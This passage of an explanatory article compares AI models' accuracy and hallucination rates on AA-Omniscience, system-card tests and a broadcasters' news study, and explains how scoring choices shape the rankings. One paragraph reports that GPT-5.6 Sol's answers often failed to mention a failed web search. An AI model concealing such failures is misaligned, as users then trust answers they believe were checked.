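| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 4.8 | 48% | 46% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | just above 0 | 64% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | −6 | 26% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 39% | 49% | −10 | 81% | 56% |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate of all the models because it often abstained. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as GPT-5. On 100 of these questions, Haiku would give about 22 false answers and 16 right ones, while GPT-5 would give about 49 false answers and 39 right ones.

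Whether GPT-5 or Haiku ranks higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could deduct half a point for a wrong answer instead of a full point. GPT-5 would then score about 14 and Haiku about 5.

Luck in a single run probably had little effect on the ranking. The researchers ran the test ten times on a sample of models, and the net scores hardly changed.

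### Progress since then

Scores on the original version of the test rose quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro soon reached 13, mostly because it answered more questions correctly. Its accuracy was about 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's, which implies that it answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly. By spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with 33. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and GPT-6 Astra later led the leaderboard with 44.

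More knowledge did not always raise the net score. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Fable 5. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, a record at the time, but the hallucination rate also rose, from 63.6% to 72.6%. The two models' net scores were level.

Although the hallucination rate rose nine points, wrong answers rose only from 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. These percentages come from multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model did not get right. The hallucination rate rose more because it is divided by that share, which shrank as the newer model abstained less often.

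In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed saturated questions and the 600 questions it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades it instead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most models scored lower on it even though they had not changed, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. The rise from 4.8 to 44 on the original test is a better guide to progress than any comparison between versions.

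On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%. The published figures imply the following results for Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of right and wrong answers |
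|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 69% | 24% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, while Gemini 4 Carbon is much better at abstaining when it can't answer correctly. If the penalty for a wrong answer were less than about half a point, Fable 5.1 would score higher than Carbon.

The lowest hallucination rate, 4%, belonged to another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. (Later releases, such as Gemini 4 Neon in mid-November, may have changed the order.)

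### Model size

Only the open-weight models, which anyone can download, can be compared by size, because their developers publish parameter counts. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were clearly more accurate, which agrees with the controlled experiments on recall. But they did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and size alone did not predict the net score.

At launch, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek R1 were the most accurate open models. Llama 3.1 405B is smaller than the Kimi K2 models but had a higher net score, because its hallucination rate was only 51%. Two Nvidia models, Nemotron Nano 9B V2 and Llama Nemotron Super 49B v1.5, also had higher net scores than other models of similar or larger size.

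A more extreme example from 2026 is MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. It had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, on the last leaderboard for the original test. It must have abstained on, or partly answered, 99% of the questions it did not get right. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have a rate of 0%.

The formulas show how knowledge and caution each affect the net score. If a model's accuracy is a and its hallucination rate is h, then:

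net score = 100 × (a − h × (1 − a))

A model that answers 20% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 80% gets a net score of −44. Doubling its accuracy to 40% at the same hallucination rate would raise the score to −8. Cutting the hallucination rate to 20%, with accuracy still at 20%, would raise it to 4. For a model that knows little, learning to abstain can therefore raise the score more than a large increase in size, although only the increase in size would give users more right answers.

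General ability doesn't reliably predict either quantity. Jackson and colleagues found that MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on Artificial Analysis' general index but poorly on AA-Omniscience, while Llama 3.1 405B did the opposite. The general index has also become a weaker indicator of model size. In August 2026, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen 3.8 scored within one point of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is about 60 times as large (Willison, 2026). If small models catch up in general ability faster than in factual recall, a high general score will become less useful for predicting how many facts a model knows.

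Elon Musk said that Grok 4, a closed model, has three trillion parameters. Artificial Analysis suggested that this size might explain its top accuracy at launch. But GPT-5 was about as accurate, and OpenAI has not published that model's size.

### Differences by subject

No model led in every subject at launch. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

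Grok 4 Fast came sixteenth overall but seventh in science, engineering and mathematics. Two models from the same company did unusually well in the same subject, so their shared training may matter as well as their size. An overall ranking does not show this kind of interaction between model and task.

A narrow lead in a subject such as law might disappear on a new set of questions. If a subject has 1,000 questions, a net score like that of Claude 4.1 Opus has a margin of error of about five points as an estimate of the score on all similar questions. Most of the sources also come from English-speaking countries, so the results may not apply to French law, for example.

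### What OpenAI reports about its own models

OpenAI's April 2025 system card (a safety report published with a model) includes results on PersonQA, the company's test of publicly available facts about people. The newer reasoning model, o3, answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1, but its hallucination rate was 33%, about twice o1's 16%. The smaller o4-mini did worse than both, with 36% correct and a hallucination rate of 48%.

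OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more right ones and more wrong ones. This explains only part of the increase. If the hallucination rates are shares of all questions, o3 was also more likely to be wrong when it answered. It attempted 92% of the questions and got 36% of those wrong, while the older o1 attempted 63% and got 25% of those wrong.

Later that year, the trend reversed in the GPT-5 system card, which used a very different measure. OpenAI checked responses to real ChatGPT prompts with web browsing turned on.

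| Model | Incorrect claims, out of all claims | Responses with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 without thinking | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Little of this improvement comes from making fewer claims. The figures imply that o3 made about 1.1 incorrect claims per response and GPT-5 with thinking made about 0.3, while correct claims fell only from 7.7 to 7.2.

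GPT-5's 4.5% here and its 81% on AA-Omniscience are compatible because they have different denominators and come from different tests. The 4.5% comes from a test of everyday requests with web search, and the 81% from a test of hard questions without it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tests the company's newest large model on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as containing factual errors, so errors were likely. It measures how often a model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at settings with very little reasoning.

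OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. If GPT-5.6 Sol made some of the flagged errors, the selection of conversations also biases the comparison against Sol, as the selection of questions for SimpleQA Verified probably biased results against GPT-4o. This bias would affect the first measure less than the second, because the first also counts any new errors that Astra makes.

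Another test in the same system card comes closer to measuring abstention. The model is given a task that normally requires a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol's final answer didn't mention the failed search in 77.8% of cases, compared with 1.6% for Astra. Users who aren't told that the search failed will think the answer has been checked, so this improvement matters even if Astra can recall no more facts than Sol.

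### Figures from Anthropic and Google

Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, did well on two tests of recall. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card, it correctly answered 70.2% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified and 70.8% of those in AA-Omniscience. The AA-Omniscience score is higher than the 67.2% that Artificial Analysis listed as the record in September, but Anthropic may have run the test differently.

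The system card also includes a test in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when researchers collected them. Mythos Preview had the lowest share of incorrect answers, 12.1%, and tended to say it was unsure instead of guessing.

Google compares its models with others on the FACTS tests. When the combined leaderboard launched in December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8%, and GPT-5 scored 61.8%.

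| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from memory | 76.4% | 55.8% |
| Questions answered with web search | 83.8% | 77.7% |
| Questions about images | 46.1% | 44.1% |
| Answers based on a document | 69.0% | 69.6% |

Almost three-quarters of Gemini's overall lead came from the memory test. The difference in summarizing documents was very small, so the overall scores would have misled someone who wanted a model for that task. Both companies have released several models since then, so these scores are more useful for understanding how the tests differ than for judging which company is ahead now.

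### Errors in answers about the news

In 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised a test of AI assistants. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. According to a summary by Voronoi, a site that publishes charts, the assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of cases.

That figure is the share of answers with at least one significant problem of any kind, including missing or misleading sources as well as false statements. Sourcing problems affected 31% of the answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%.

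Even the 20% is about four times OpenAI's figure for GPT-5 with thinking, which was 4.8% of responses containing a major error. News changes quickly, so an assistant that relies on old information will make more mistakes about it than about most subjects. The broadcasters also used human judges and the assistants' consumer versions, while OpenAI tested a specific model. The gap shows that a low error rate on average ChatGPT traffic doesn't guarantee a low rate on news, but because of these differences it can't show whether OpenAI's figure was too low.

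### What changes along with the model

None of these product comparisons can isolate the effect of size. OpenAI changed the training, and possibly the size, between o3 and GPT-5. The same problem applies to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Fable 5.1 generated about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis' general index, so some of its extra accuracy may have come from longer reasoning.

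A product's score may include answers from more than one model. When Anthropic's safety checks flag a request, its fallback system sometimes sends it to a different Claude model. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 in June, the fallback handled about 8% of tasks across the general index, mostly scientific questions from tests that included AA-Omniscience. Some of the answers credited to Fable 5 therefore came from Claude Opus 4.8.

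Search causes a similar difficulty, because results with browsing measure the whole system and cannot show whether a larger model would have remembered more.

Results for the same model also change between reports. Aigazine, a news site, reports that the later GPT-5.2 system card lists GPT-5 with thinking at 1.1% for incorrect claims and 7.3% for responses with a major error, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in the GPT-5 system card. The rate of incorrect claims fell by about three-quarters while the rate of responses with a major error rose by about half, so a change in the prompts, grading or definitions is a much more likely cause than a change in the model.

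In the later report, OpenAI measured both models together, and the error rate fell from 1.1% to 0.8% with GPT-5.2, or by about 27%. Comparing the 4.5% from the earlier report with that 0.8% would suggest a fall of more than 80%. The GPT-6 Astra system card similarly warns that its safety test scores generally can't be compared directly with those in earlier reports, because of changes in graders and datasets.
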